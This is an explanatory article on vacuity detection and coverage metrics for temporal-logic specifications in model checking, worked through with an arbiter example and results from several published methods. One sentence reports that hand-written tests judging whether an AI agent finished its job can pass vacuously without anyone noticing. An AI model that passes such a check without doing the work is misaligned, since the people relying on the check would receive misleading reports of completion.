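# Vacuity detection and coverage metrics for formal specifications

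## Why a passing specification may say nothing

A formal specification states in a mathematical language what a system must do. Engineers write specifications for circuits, communication protocols, programs and controllers, then use a software tool to prove that the system meets them. Vacuity detection and coverage metrics check the specification after such a proof succeeds. These checks are needed because a proof can succeed without showing much about the system. For example, a rule about how a device answers requests is true of a device that never receives one. Even when every clause of a specification affects whether the proof succeeds, the specification can leave most of the device's behaviour unconstrained.

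Vacuity detection and coverage metrics developed around model checking, which the hardware and software industries now use widely. *Introduction to model checking* (Clarke, Henzinger and Veith, 2018) describes it as a computer-assisted method for analysing systems that move from state to state. A little logic and an example will show how a model checker's proof can be correct but establish very little.

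### A model and two properties

Here, a model is a finite description of a system, consisting of states, labels for the facts true in each state, and transitions between states. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses the standard formal version, the Kripke structure, which has one start state and at least one transition out of every state. A run of the system can therefore always continue, and a trace is one such run, an infinite sequence of states.

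Take an arbiter, a device that hands out access to something several users share, such as a printer:

| State | Facts true in it | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | none: the arbiter is idle | s0, s1 |
| s1 | req | s2 |
| s2 | grant | s0 |

In s0 the arbiter either stays idle or receives a request and moves to s1. It always issues the grant in the next step, at s2, and then returns to s0. One trace of this model stays at s0 forever. Another cycles through s0, s1 and s2 without pausing. There are infinitely many others, because the arbiter can stay idle for any number of steps between two requests. Users decide when to send requests, so the model describes both the arbiter and its environment.

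Specifications of such systems concern what happens over time, and temporal logic adds operators for this to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Amir Pnueli proposed its linear form, linear temporal logic, for program verification in 1977. G φ means that φ holds at every moment from now on, F φ that it holds at some moment from now on (the present one counts), and X φ that it holds at the next moment. To be exact about it, write a trace π as π(0), π(1), π(2) and so on, and write π_i for the part of the trace that begins at position i. A plain fact such as req holds on π if it is true in the state π(0). Then:

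- G φ holds on π if φ holds on π_i for every i ≥ 0;
- F φ holds on π if φ holds on π_i for at least one i ≥ 0;
- X φ holds on π if φ holds on π_1.

A model satisfies a formula when every trace from the start state does. Here are two formulas for the arbiter:

- P1: G(req → F grant)
- P2: G(not req → X not grant)

P1 means that a grant eventually follows every request. P2 means that a grant never comes right after a moment without a request, so that nobody gets the printer without asking. P1 holds because the only state with a request is s1, and its one exit leads to s2, where grant is true. The states without a request are s0, which leads to s0 or s1, and s2, which leads to s0. Grant is false in both s0 and s1, so P2 holds too.

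Much of the literature instead uses branching-time logics such as CTL, which put a quantifier over runs in front of each temporal operator. A means every run from the current state, and E means some run. In CTL, P1 becomes AG(req → AF grant). For this formula, the change of notation doesn't affect which models satisfy it.

### Why an "if" that never comes true does no harm

The arrow in P1 and P2 is the "if ... then" of classical logic. The formula p → q is false only when p (the antecedent) is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false, whatever q may be. It is equivalent to "not p, or q".

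General rules need this convention, though people often find it perverse at first. If a building requires everyone who enters to sign the book, a minute in which nobody enters does not break the rule. Similarly, P1 has to hold at every moment of every trace, and at most moments there is no request. If an implication with a false antecedent counted as false, P1 would fail at the first state of an arbiter that works perfectly. Judging P1 only at moments with a request would not help, because P1 would still pass in a system where no request ever comes.

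So the convention has to stay, despite its awkward consequence. If requests never occur, P1 is vacuously true, and so is G(req → G not grant), under which a request would bar all later grants. The two formulas look like opposites, but they conflict only in a system where requests occur. *LASA* (2025), which concerns security properties for chips written with the help of language models, repeats the warning that "always, if p then eventually q" is vacuously true in a model where p never occurs.

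### What a model checker returns

Model checking exhaustively searches for a violation. In the usual method for linear temporal logic, the tool negates the formula and builds an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the traces on which the original formula fails. It then runs the automaton in step with the model and looks for a trace that the model can produce and the automaton accepts. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but Ball and Kupferman note in *Vacuity in Testing* that the size of the system is normally the bottleneck.

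Suppose someone mistakenly gives the arbiter an extra transition from s1 back to s0, so that it can drop a request. The tool now finds a violation of P1 and returns a counterexample, such as the trace that goes from s0 to s1, back to s0, and then stays idle forever. An engineer can read this trace and see at which step the request was lost. The tool can print such a trace because any finite model with a violating trace has one that consists of a finite path leading into a loop.

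When a model checker finds no counterexample, the formula holds and there is no trace to print. Early model checkers reported success and stopped, which seems reasonable, as Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi observe in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, since a pass means the design is correct with respect to the specification. But a pass doesn't reveal whether the model misrepresents the system or the formula misstates what the engineer wanted. A failure exposes these errors because the person reading a bogus counterexample can see that it is bogus.

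One remedy is for the tool to print a trace after a pass as well as after a failure. Kupferman and Vardi discuss such a trace, the "interesting witness", in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003). For P1, it is a trace that satisfies the formula and contains a request, such as the cycle s0, s1, s2. If the tool reports that no such trace exists, the engineer learns that no request ever occurs, which the pass alone does not show.

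### The same pass with a broken arbiter

If we delete the transition from s0 to s1, the model is still legitimate because s0 keeps its transition to itself. But s1 and s2 become unreachable, and the only remaining trace stays in s0 forever. No request ever occurs on this trace, so the antecedent of P1 is always false, P1 holds, and the tool's output is the same as before.

P1 holds in both models, but its truth in the cut-down model gives no information about how the arbiter treats requests. In the complete model, P1 depends on the grant at s2. Erasing that label leaves a request unanswered, so P1 fails. In the cut-down model, P1 still holds if we erase the label, or if we make s1 loop to itself so that a request would wait forever.

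P1 survived the deletion because a formula about all traces fails only if some trace violates it, and removing a transition can remove traces but never add one. Chockler and her co-authors note that a design with a disabled branch likewise has fewer behaviours than the original, so it satisfies every property of all runs that the original satisfied. A fault that only suppresses behaviour therefore cannot make such a property fail. For example, if P1 and P2 pass on a design, they will still pass after a change that cuts off all requests.

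The fault may also lie outside the arbiter, in the model of the environment that sends it requests. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out that if this model never produces a request, the environment alone guarantees the property, which then holds for any system in that environment. Even an arbiter with no granting circuitry would pass. A mistake in the specification can have the same effect, for example if req in the formula refers to a wire that never carries a signal. IBM researchers in Haifa found that vacuous passes were common in the first verification runs on new hardware.

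The oldest name for the trouble with P1 is antecedent failure, which means that an implication holds only because its "if" part never becomes true. Gurfinkel and Chechik credit the term to Beatty and Bryant's *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994). Beatty and Bryant extracted the circuit of a 16-bit processor from the layout of the fabricated chip and checked it against high-level specifications. Their method needed little more than a symbolic simulator, a program that runs a circuit on symbols that each stand for many input values. Earlier work on microprocessors had needed an automatic theorem prover.

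A formula can pass vacuously even without antecedent failure, as P2 shows. In the cut-down model, the antecedent of P2, "not req", is true at every moment. But no grant ever occurs, so G(X not grant), which is P2 without its antecedent, also holds. In the complete model the antecedent is necessary, because a grant follows s1 and G(X not grant) is therefore false. In general, a formula passes vacuously when it holds but some part of it has no effect on whether it holds.

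*Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity after a specification passes. In the software that runs AI agents, a hand-written test often decides whether an agent has finished its job. The paper argues that no equivalent check exists for these tests, so vacuous passes recur unnoticed.

### Vacuity and coverage

Even after an engineer restores the missing transition and confirms that every part of P1 and P2 affects the result, the specification may still be inadequate. An arbiter could leave a user waiting, with req still true, for a thousand steps before it issues the grant. P1 would hold because F sets no deadline, and P2 would hold because the grant comes directly after a step with a request. Neither formula would be vacuous, even though probably nobody wants an arbiter this slow.

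A vacuity check tests whether every part of the formula affects the result, while a coverage check tests whether every part of the system does. In the three-state arbiter, the grant at s2 matters because P1 fails without it. But changing req from false to true at s2 makes no difference, since P1 still holds because the grant is present, and P2 still holds because its antecedent is false. The specification therefore leaves open whether a user should withdraw a request by the time the grant arrives, which could be a serious omission in a real protocol.

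The word "coverage" comes from testing. Testers run a system on chosen inputs, measure which lines of code or which states those runs reached, and try more inputs if the figure is low. Chockler and her colleagues explain why this measure can't be applied unchanged to model checking. A model checker visits every reachable state of the model whatever the formula, so even a worthless specification would score 100%. Instead, a part of the system counts as covered if changing it (which produces a "mutant") would make some property fail.

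Such a measure is also useful because people write specifications by hand, and the writer is often the system's designer. If the designer never thought about some behaviour, it can go wrong in the design and will also be missing from the specification. Verification will not catch the error because no formula concerns that behaviour, and the designer is unlikely to find it by rereading the specification carefully.

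Although vacuity detection and coverage checking have separate histories, Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, argues that they are in many respects the same operation, because both repeat the verification on a deliberately changed input. Vacuity detection changes the formula, and coverage checking changes the system. In both cases, passing again indicates a problem. If the altered formula still holds, the part that changed did not contribute to the original result, and if the altered system still passes, the specification does not constrain the part that changed.

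## Detecting vacuity by replacing parts of a formula

A model checker can easily repeat a verification with a changed formula, but a formula can be changed in infinitely many ways, and one change that makes no difference proves little. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, who worked on hardware verification at IBM in Haifa, made it practical to detect vacuity this way in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). Their method relies on a definition of when part of a formula matters.

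Let φ be a formula with a subformula ψ, and let φ[ψ ← ξ] be φ with ψ replaced by ξ. The subformula ψ affects φ in a model M if, for some ξ, M satisfies exactly one of φ and φ[ψ ← ξ]. A formula that M satisfies passes vacuously if some subformula does not affect it in M. *LASA* applies this definition to its security properties almost word for word.

In the arbiter that never receives a request, "F grant" does not affect P1, G(req → F grant). Replacing it with any other formula, such as "G not grant", "X req" or "false", leaves P1 true because req is never true. In the complete arbiter, one replacement that makes P1 fail is enough to show that "F grant" affects P1. Showing that part of a formula has no effect is harder, because a tool would apparently have to try every possible formula in its place.

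### Why one replacement is enough

The way out is that the possible replacements have a worst case. Call a formula α stronger than β if β holds wherever α holds. "False" is stronger than every formula, because it holds nowhere, and every formula is stronger than "true". Now follow what happens to P1 as "F grant" gives way to something stronger:

1. "False" is stronger than any formula ξ.
2. So "req → false" is stronger than "req → ξ". Wherever the former holds there is no request, and then the latter holds as well.
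3. So G(req → false) is stronger than G(req → ξ), because G only demands the same thing at every moment.

If a model satisfies G(req → false), it therefore satisfies P1 with any ξ whatever in place of "F grant".

The same steps work for other formulas, but the replacement for ψ depends on the operators around it. Strengthening an operand of "and", "or", G, F or X also strengthens the result. "Not" reverses this direction, and so does the left side of an arrow, since p → q is the same as "not p, or q". If ψ is under an even number of reversals, it has positive polarity, and replacing it with "false" makes φ strongest. If the number is odd, ψ has negative polarity, and the replacement is "true". In P2, G(not req → X not grant), req has positive polarity because it is under two reversals, the "not" and the left side of the arrow.

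Suppose that M satisfies φ and that ψ occurs in φ once. Let ⊥ stand for whichever constant, true or false, makes φ strongest when it replaces ψ. Then ψ does not affect φ in M exactly when M satisfies φ[ψ ← ⊥]. If M satisfies this strongest version, it satisfies every other version, so no replacement changes the verdict. If M does not satisfy it, replacing ψ with ⊥ changes the verdict.

The argument requires that ψ occur only once. If req appears on both sides of an implication, replacing it with "true" may give the strongest formula on the left, while "false" does so on the right. Researchers have proposed several rival definitions for such formulas. Gurfinkel and Chechik accept that the 1997 definition captures the intuitive meaning of vacuity for a single occurrence.

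A tool doesn't have to test every subformula. Suppose "F grant" does not affect P1. Then P1 still passes whatever we replace it with, including "F false", which we get by replacing only grant with false. So grant does not affect P1 either. In general, if a subformula does not affect the formula, neither does any smaller part inside it, so the tool only needs to test the smallest parts, the atomic propositions. Each one takes one extra model-checking run. P1 and P2 have two each, so checking the arbiter's specification for vacuity takes four extra runs.

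### The method on the arbiter

| Formula | Part | Replacement | What the formula becomes | Complete arbiter | Arbiter without requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | grant | false | G(not req) | fails | passes |
| P1 | req | true | G F grant | fails | fails |
| P2 | req | false | G X not grant | fails | passes |
| P2 | grant | true | G req | fails | fails |

On the complete arbiter every strengthened formula fails, so neither property passes vacuously. On the arbiter without requests, one of the four strengthened formulas holds for each property, and that formula shows why the property passes vacuously. For P1 it is G(not req), which means that no request ever occurs. For P2 it is G X not grant, which means that no grant ever occurs after the start.

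When the model checker refutes G(not req) on the complete arbiter, it prints a counterexample. This trace must reach s1, where req is true, and the only transition from s1 goes to s2, so the trace begins s0, s1, s2. The complete arbiter satisfies P1 on every trace, including this one, so the counterexample to the strengthened formula is an interesting witness for P1. The tool needs no extra check to produce this witness, since it has to check the strengthened formula anyway.

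The same reasoning applies to any formula about all traces. If a model satisfies φ, any of its traces that violates φ[ψ ← ⊥] is one on which ψ affects whether the formula holds. Some of these traces are more informative than others. The counterexample to G F grant is the trace that stays idle forever. It shows that P1 needs its antecedent, since an idle arbiter would otherwise violate the property, but it doesn't show how the arbiter handles a request.

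### The single witness formula of 1997

To keep the check to one extra model-checking run per formula, Beer and her colleagues restricted the formulas they handled and tested only some parts of each. The formulas belong to a subset of CTL that they named w-ACTL. Its only quantifier over runs of the system is A, "every run", and each operator that joins two formulas, such as "and" or the arrow, has at most one operand that contains temporal operators.

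That restriction determines which operand is important. The operand with the temporal operators usually expresses the requirement, and the other, a condition on the current state, describes when the requirement applies. In AG(req → AF grant), the CTL version of P1, the important operand is "AF grant". A tool follows the important operands inwards until no temporal operators are left, which here leads to "grant". It replaces that smallest important subformula with "false" to obtain the witness formula w(φ), here AG(req → AF false), which simplifies to AG(not req).

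If φ and w(φ) both pass, φ has passed vacuously. If φ passes and w(φ) fails, the counterexample to w(φ) is an interesting witness for φ. Checking w(φ) once covers every important subformula, because these subformulas are nested, as grant is inside "AF grant", and if an outer one does not affect the result, neither does the innermost.

However, a tool that checks only w(φ) does not test whether the antecedent matters. For P2, in CTL, w(φ) is AG(not req → AX false), which is equivalent to AG req. This formula fails even on the arbiter without requests, because req is false in s0. The 1997 method therefore detects the broken arbiter through P1 but reports no problem with P2, although P2's antecedent does not affect the result there.

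### What IBM found, and how far to trust it

Beer and her colleagues reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously during the first formal verification runs on a new hardware design. They wrote that these vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. They also had engineers read the interesting witnesses for formulas that had passed non-vacuously, and the witnesses revealed a problem for about 10% of these formulas.

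The second figure is more surprising because these formulas had passed both the model checker and the vacuity check. In the arbiter, for example, P1 and P2 do not specify whether a user may withdraw a request by the time the grant arrives, and in the witness s0, s1, s2 a user does so. An engineer who knows that the protocol forbids this will see the mistake at once.

Both are round numbers that a verification group gave from its own experience of using its own tool on its own company's designs. They do not come from a controlled study, and the group that built the check also judged which findings were real. I am inclined to believe the order of magnitude, since a group with designs to deliver has little reason to run a check that wastes its time. "Always" is harder to accept as a general rule, because Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that verifiers do not regard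 every vacuity found in practice as a problem, and Ben-David was one of the four who wrote the 1997 paper. The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The witness formula puts "false" in place of the part that the property exists to check, and a property that still passes usually has a serious problem. A finer check also finds smaller and more debatable problems.

### Testing every part

Kupferman and Vardi made the check finer by testing every subformula, without distinguishing important operands from unimportant ones. They also extended the method to CTL*, a logic that contains both CTL and linear temporal logic. If checking a formula of length n in a given model takes time C(n), their method takes time at most on the order of C(|φ|) · |φ| for a formula φ of length |φ|, or again about one run for each part. They also showed that a single trace may not be enough for an interesting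 witness when the formula contains the quantifier E, "some run". For example, one trace cannot show that from every state it visits, some run reaches a grant. Deciding whether a single trace is enough is PSPACE-complete for CTL*, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

This work left open whether the extra checks were practical to run and whether they would find anything engineers cared about. Purandare and Somenzi addressed both questions for CTL in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002).

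Purandare and Somenzi's best example is a floating-point multiplier that takes three clock cycles per operation. Most of its properties have the form AG(p → AX AX AX q), meaning that whenever p holds, q holds three cycles later. The 1997 witness formula for such a property reduces to AG(not p), which fails because p holds in the first cycle, so the 1997 method found no vacuity. Purandare and Somenzi then replaced every plain fact in turn. One formula said that if an operation starts on two valid inputs, the output is valid, where "valid" excludes a class of very small numbers that the model does not implement. Of its 24 replacements, 20 passed. By examining those, they found that the model's environment never assigned a value to the input that starts the multiplier, that an overflow could make the top bit of the exponent wrong, and that the output was always valid, whatever the inputs, so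 the formula did not need its antecedent. The first two were bugs, while the third only meant that they could write a stronger property.

Purandare and Somenzi also give an example of noise. In the dining philosophers problem, neighbours at a round table share chopsticks, and each philosopher is thinking, holding the left chopstick, holding the right one, or holding both. The natural formula for saying that two neighbours never hold the same chopstick lists the states in which each of them has it. If the model stores those four states as two bits, one per chopstick, the check reports vacuous passes, because the formula could refer to the two bits directly. The shorter formula is equivalent, so adopting it gains nothing. They considered this noise acceptable given the bugs the check found elsewhere.

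On 88 models with 588 formulas between them, their tool produced these counts:

| | Testing every plain fact | 1997 witness formula |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas the method can handle | 588 | 411 |
| Formulas with a vacuous pass | 100 (17%) | 34 (6%) |
| Models with a vacuous pass | 35 (40%) | 8 (9%) |

The thorough check generated 2,880 strengthened formulas, of which 547 (19%) passed. The similarity to IBM's 20% is probably a coincidence. IBM counted first runs on new designs and used the coarser method, for which the figure here is 6%. Many of the 88 models were examples that had been in circulation for some time, so one would expect fewer gross errors in them. The passes are also concentrated in a few models. Six account for 375 of the 547, while one bus arbiter with 33 properties had none in 300 attempts. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular design, but comparing the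 two methods on the same formulas is informative, and the thorough one flagged about three times as many.

The thorough check usually took about as long as plain model checking, and occasionally less time. It saves time by using the same ordering that makes the polarity argument work. A CTL model checker works through a formula from the inside out, computing the set of states in which each subformula holds. For operators such as "always", it starts from a rough guess at this set and corrects it repeatedly until nothing changes. When a tool handles a formula and its strengthened versions together, some sets are known in advance to lie inside others, so each result gives a better starting guess for the next. Purandare and Somenzi did all the checks in one pass through the formula. In the worst case the work still grows with the square of the formula's length, but formulas that cause this seem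 to be uncommon in practice.

### Reusing the proof

Another way to save runs is to examine how the model checker reached its verdict. Namjoshi (2004), in *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking*, argued that vacuity is fundamentally a defect in the justification for a pass. A model checker can produce that justification as an explicit proof, which a tool can examine with little computation after a single run. This definition of vacuity is deliberately narrower than earlier ones because, roughly, a subformula is idle only if no proof of the property uses it.

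The 1997 definition and Namjoshi's account disagree about the property "G p or G q" in a system of two independent halves, where one half keeps p true forever and the other keeps q true forever. The property still passes when either p or q alone is replaced with "false", so both are idle by the 1997 definition. But one proof of the property uses p and another uses q, so neither is idle on Namjoshi's account. Which answer an engineer wants depends on whether a needless alternative in a specification counts as a fault.

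Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*, kept the broader definition and used proofs only to avoid some of the runs. They work with bounded model checking, which looks for violations within a fixed number of steps k. The tool encodes the question as a formula of propositional logic, with a separate variable for each fact at each step. Some of the formula's clauses describe the model and the rest describe a violation of the property. A SAT solver then looks for values that make all the clauses true. If there are none, the property holds up to k steps, and the solver can produce a proof that derives a contradiction from the clauses.

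The direct way to test whether a fact p in the property matters is to replace it with a new variable that the model does not constrain and rerun the check. If p occurs only once, this gives the same answer as replacing it with true or false, whichever makes the property stronger. The proof from the first run can sometimes make the second unnecessary. If p does not connect the model's clauses with the property's clauses in that proof, the contradiction remains after the replacement, so the property holds regardless of p.

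Simmonds and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which p and q are both true at the start, and p at one step forces q at the next. The property X(p or q) holds because q is true at step 1, so p is idle in it. The proof still includes p, because q at step 1 is derived from p at step 0. But p at step 0 occurs only in clauses from the model, and p at step 1 only in clauses from the property. Their test, called local irrelevance, checks for this separation. It never wrongly labels a fact idle, but it can miss an idle one. In the system with two independent halves, the solver may prove "G p or G q" using p, and that proof does not show that p was unnecessary. Their tool, VaqTree, therefore still runs the direct method on every fact that the proof does not settle.

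On 121 test cases, VaqTree with local irrelevance was faster than the direct method in 70, and in 20 of those by a factor of ten or more. In most of the others it was at most 3% slower. VaqTree saves less time when few of the facts can be settled from the proof. For a property with eight facts on an IBM design, all of them idle, the original check took about 11 seconds and the direct method another 118. VaqTree identified two of the eight from the proof in a third of a second, but needed 89 seconds in all to confirm the remaining six. Simmonds and colleagues also tried a more exact test, which follows each fact through the individual steps of the proof. It found more idle facts than local irrelevance in only five cases, and on some large proofs it was much slower than the direct method.

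These results depend on the bound k. A fact that affects the property within 20 steps will still affect it within 30, so a tool need not test it again at the higher bound. But a fact that has no effect within 20 steps may have one at a higher bound, for instance if the first request can only arrive at step 21.

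## Competing definitions of vacuity

The test that replaces a part with true or false works only if that part has a single polarity, and many natural properties mention a fact twice. For example, a user who requests the printer may have to keep the request up until the grant arrives. This property is written G(req → (req U grant)), where p U q means that q holds now or later and p holds at every moment before that. Here req appears on both sides of the arrow, so it has both polarities. Bustan, Flaisher and colleagues (2005) point out in *Regular Vacuity* that industrial specification languages also have operators such as "exclusive or", under which even a single occurrence has both polarities, because "p xor q" is short for "(p and not q) or (not p and q)".

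A tool could still test the occurrences one at a time, but the results can mislead. For example, G(p → F p) holds on every trace because F includes the present moment, so a pass gives no information about the system. An engineer might write this formula by accident if two signal names refer to the same wire. On a trace where p holds only at the first moment, replacing the second p with false gives G ¬p, which fails at the first moment. Replacing the first p with true gives G F p, which fails because p never recurs. Each occurrence affects the result, so the check does not flag the formula as vacuous. This happens because the check changes one p and leaves the other in place. Replacing both with the same formula ξ gives G(ξ → F ξ), which holds whatever ξ is.

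### Which replacements count

The replacement therefore has to cover every occurrence at once, but then trying both constants, true and false, is not enough. Replacing p with true turns X p → p into X true → true, and replacing it with false gives X false → false. Both hold in every model. But X p → p fails on any trace where p is false now and true at the next moment, so p affects whether the formula holds.

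Gurfinkel and Chechik use the term syntactic vacuity for the 1997 definition extended to all occurrences of a subformula. Under this definition, φ is vacuous in ψ if no replacement for ψ that the logic can express over the model's atomic propositions changes whether the model satisfies φ. This definition gives odd results, although it seems the obvious generalisation.

Consider a model with one state, labelled p, whose only transition leads back to itself. Its single trace is the same from every moment onwards. The temporal operators G, F, X and U refer only to the present and the future, so any formula built from them has the same truth value at every moment. X ξ → ξ therefore holds for every ξ, and X p → p is syntactically vacuous in p. Now add a signal q, such as a clock elsewhere on the chip, that is false at the start and alternates at every step. X q → q fails at the start, so replacing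 p with q changes the verdict. X p → p is therefore no longer syntactically vacuous in p, even though p behaves as before and the property does not mention q.

Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003) proposed varying the truth of the subformula directly instead of rewriting its text. Let x be a new proposition that may hold at any set of positions along a trace. Then ψ is trace vacuous in φ if φ[ψ ← x] holds on every trace of M for every such set, written M ⊨ ∀x φ[ψ ← x]. In the one-state model, let x be false at position 0 and true at position 1. Then X x → x fails, so p is not trace vacuous, whether or not the model includes q. Flaisher's thesis *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, which extends this work, proves that trace vacuity depends only on the sequences of values that the formula's own propositions take in the model, so adding an unrelated variable does not affect it.

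Syntactic vacuity also depends on which operators the logic has. In Flaisher's example, p holds only at position 0 of a trace and q holds at every later position, so the trace satisfies X q → X X q. Nothing changes from position 1 on, so no formula about the future can be true at position 1 and false at position 2, and the property is syntactically vacuous in q. If we add an operator for "at the previous moment", the formula "p held at the previous moment" is true at position 1 and false at position 2. Replacing q with this formula makes the property fail, so the same property is no longer vacuous on the same model.

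An engineer would want to know that p never changes in the one-state model, and the syntactic verdict could be defended on that ground. But it would be more reliable to check directly whether p ever changes, because the syntactic check detects a constant p only when nothing else in the model changes either.

Flaisher also considers structure vacuity, under which x may hold in any set of states but must have the same value each time a trace returns to a state. This is the weakest of the three definitions for linear temporal logic. A trace vacuous formula is always syntactically vacuous, and a syntactically vacuous one is structure vacuous, provided that no two states of the model have the same labels. (The proof needs a formula that is true in exactly the chosen states.)

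Flaisher shows that syntactic and structure vacuity differ, using the property "p, or G F q, or F G not p" and a model that starts in a state labelled p, where it can stay or visit a state labelled q and return. The test for structure vacuity replaces p with a proposition x that has one fixed value per state. If x is true in the p-state, the first alternative holds at the start. If x is false there, every trace either visits the q-state infinitely often, which satisfies G F q, or eventually stays in the p-state, which satisfies F G not x. The property is therefore structure vacuous in p. The formula G not q, however, can change value between visits to the same state. On a trace that visits the q-state once and then stays in the p-state, it is false before the visit and true afterwards. Replacing p with this formula makes all three alternatives false on that trace, so the property is not syntactically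 vacuous in p.

Trace vacuity is also easier to test. A tool makes two copies of every state, one with x true and one with x false, and lets either copy lead to both copies of each next state. Every trace of the original model then appears with every possible sequence of values for x, so one ordinary run on φ[ψ ← x] gives the answer. A symbolic model checker, which represents sets of states by formulas instead of listing them, needs only one extra variable. Testing every subformula still takes about one run per subformula. Structure vacuity is co-NP-complete in the size of the model, and Flaisher considers it completely impractical because models are far larger than formulas. For syntactic vacuity with mixed polarity, Flaisher found neither an algorithm nor a lower bound on the difficulty.

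### Branching time

Each moment on a trace has exactly one next moment, but CTL and CTL* formulas can compare the different states that may come next. For these logics, trace vacuity has the same weakness that Armoni and colleagues had criticised in the syntactic definition. Gurfinkel and Chechik show this with the property (AX p) or (AX not p), which means that p holds in every next state or in none. Trace vacuity here replaces p with a variable x that can be true or false at each point in the tree of all runs from the start state. For the one-state model, this tree is a single line, so the start has one successor. The property holds whether x is true or false there, so it is vacuous in p.

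If we add a second state with the same label to the model and let each state lead to both, an observer who sees only the labels cannot tell the difference. But the tree now branches, so x can be true at one successor and false at the other. The property fails with x in place of p, so it is no longer vacuous.

These two models are bisimilar, which means we can pair their states so that paired states have the same labels and every step from one state matches a step from its partner, in both directions. Bisimilar models satisfy exactly the same CTL* formulas. A vacuity verdict that differs between them therefore depends on how someone chose to draw the model.

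Gurfinkel and Chechik's *Extending Extended Vacuity* (2004) introduced the remedy, bisimulation vacuity. Under this definition, a property φ passes vacuously in ψ if φ[ψ ← x] holds in M and in every model bisimilar to M, however x labels their states. The formula (AX p) or (AX not p) is now non-vacuous in p in both the one-state model and its two-state version. Gurfinkel and Chechik think it should not count as vacuous in p under any reasonable definition, because every state has a next state and p has some value there. Formulas that are true in all models, such as AG(p → AF p), still count as vacuous everywhere. For linear temporal logic, bisimulation vacuity and trace vacuity coincide.

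In general, detecting bisimulation vacuity is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*, the same as deciding whether a formula is true in some model. Suppose we check a formula whose only atomic proposition is p on the one-state model. If we ignore p, all states of any model with no other propositions look alike, so that model is bisimilar to the one-state model. The formula therefore passes vacuously on the one-state model exactly when it is true in every model. A general vacuity detector could thus decide logical truth for formulas with one proposition, which Gurfinkel and Chechik prove is as hard as for formulas with many.

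For many formulas, however, ordinary model checking is enough:

- If ψ has a single polarity in φ, the syntactic, structure and bisimulation definitions agree, so the test with a constant is enough.
- If φ passes and all its quantifiers over runs are A, the doubled model with a free x settles it in one run. This class is called ACTL* and includes linear temporal logic.
- The same run works for any CTL* formula that passes, provided that ψ itself lies only under A once the negations have been moved inwards. In AG((EF q) and (p → AX p)), for example, it works for p despite the E in front of q.

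Checking the doubled model is enough for formulas with only A quantifiers. If such a formula holds in a model, it also holds in any model whose behaviour that model can match, and the doubled model can match every step of every model bisimilar to the original, whatever x does there. The hard cases are subformulas with both polarities that lie under an E. A tool cannot easily enlarge the single-polarity class, since deciding whether a CTL formula behaves as if ψ had a single polarity is EXPTIME-hard.

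Bisimulation vacuity also works well with abstraction, in which a tool checks a smaller model that has all the behaviours of the design and perhaps some extra ones. Gurfinkel and Chechik prove that if an ACTL* property passes vacuously on the abstract model, it also passes vacuously on the design. The converse fails because a property such as AG(p → AX q) may be vacuous in a design where p never occurs, but not in an abstract model that contains a spurious state with p. An engineer can therefore trust a report of vacuity from an abstract model, but a non-vacuous pass doesn't rule out vacuity in the design. Under the syntactic definition, even the report of vacuity is unreliable. Gurfinkel and Chechik conjecture that Namjoshi's narrower, proof-based definition is as robust as bisimulation vacuity, but this is an open question.

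### Several parts at once

When a formula has more than one idle part, the parts may be idle together or only separately. The two alternatives of "G p or G q" in the system with independent halves are idle only separately. The difference can identify the fault, as Gurfinkel and Chechik show in *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* with AG(p → (q or r)). If the property still passes when we replace both q and r with false, p never occurs. If it passes only when we replace one at a time, p occurs, and q and r both hold whenever it does. The first result suggests a missing input, and the second suggests a redundant alternative.

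A formula is mutually vacuous in several subformulas if replacing each with any formula, chosen independently, leaves the whole formula's truth value unchanged. The definition also applies to repeated occurrences of one proposition. When both sides of (AF p) or A(q U p) hold, replacing either p alone doesn't change the truth value, but replacing both with false makes the property fail. In G(p → F p), by contrast, replacing both occurrences of p with the same formula never changes the truth value, but replacing only one can. Flaisher concludes that a tool needs to check both whole subformulas and single occurrences.

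To find idle parts, Gurfinkel and Chechik evaluate formulas with additional truth values. In the simplest version, the tool replaces the part under test with a third value M, for "matters". "True and M" is M, because the result depends on the part, while "false and M" is false. If the whole formula evaluates to M, the part affects it. On the arbiter without requests, req → F M is true at every moment, so P1 evaluates to true and the tool reports grant as idle. A result of M is unreliable when the part occurs with mixed polarity. For example, p → p becomes M → M, which evaluates to M although p is idle, because the evaluation does not track that both sides have the same value. Gurfinkel and Chechik therefore restrict mutual vacuity to parts of single polarity.

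Finding every set of facts that are idle together requires either a model checker that supports additional truth values or up to 3ⁿ ordinary model-checking runs for n occurrences, because each occurrence can be left unchanged or replaced with true or false. Eight occurrences could require 6,561 runs. Gurfinkel and Chechik conjectured that a model checker using the additional values directly would be feasible where separate runs are not, but they gave no measurements.

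Gurfinkel and Chechik's survey mentions a still broader definition from Dong and colleagues (2002), in which a formula also counts as vacuous if a stronger requirement can replace one of its parts, such as AX p for AF p. On the complete arbiter, P1 would be vacuous in this sense, because every grant comes one step after its request and G(req → X grant) holds. This is useful to know, but the engineer may have written F so that a slower arbiter could also satisfy the rule.

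### Regular expressions

Hardware engineers often describe a sequence of events with a regular expression, a pattern built from single events by concatenation (·), choice and repetition (*). Bustan and colleagues study linear temporal logic with two operators for such patterns. "e triggers ψ" means ψ holds right after every stretch of the trace that begins now and matches e, while "e seq ψ" means ψ holds after at least one such stretch. For example, G((req · true · true) triggers ack) requires an acknowledgment three steps after every request. A design that keeps ack true forever also satisfies this formula.

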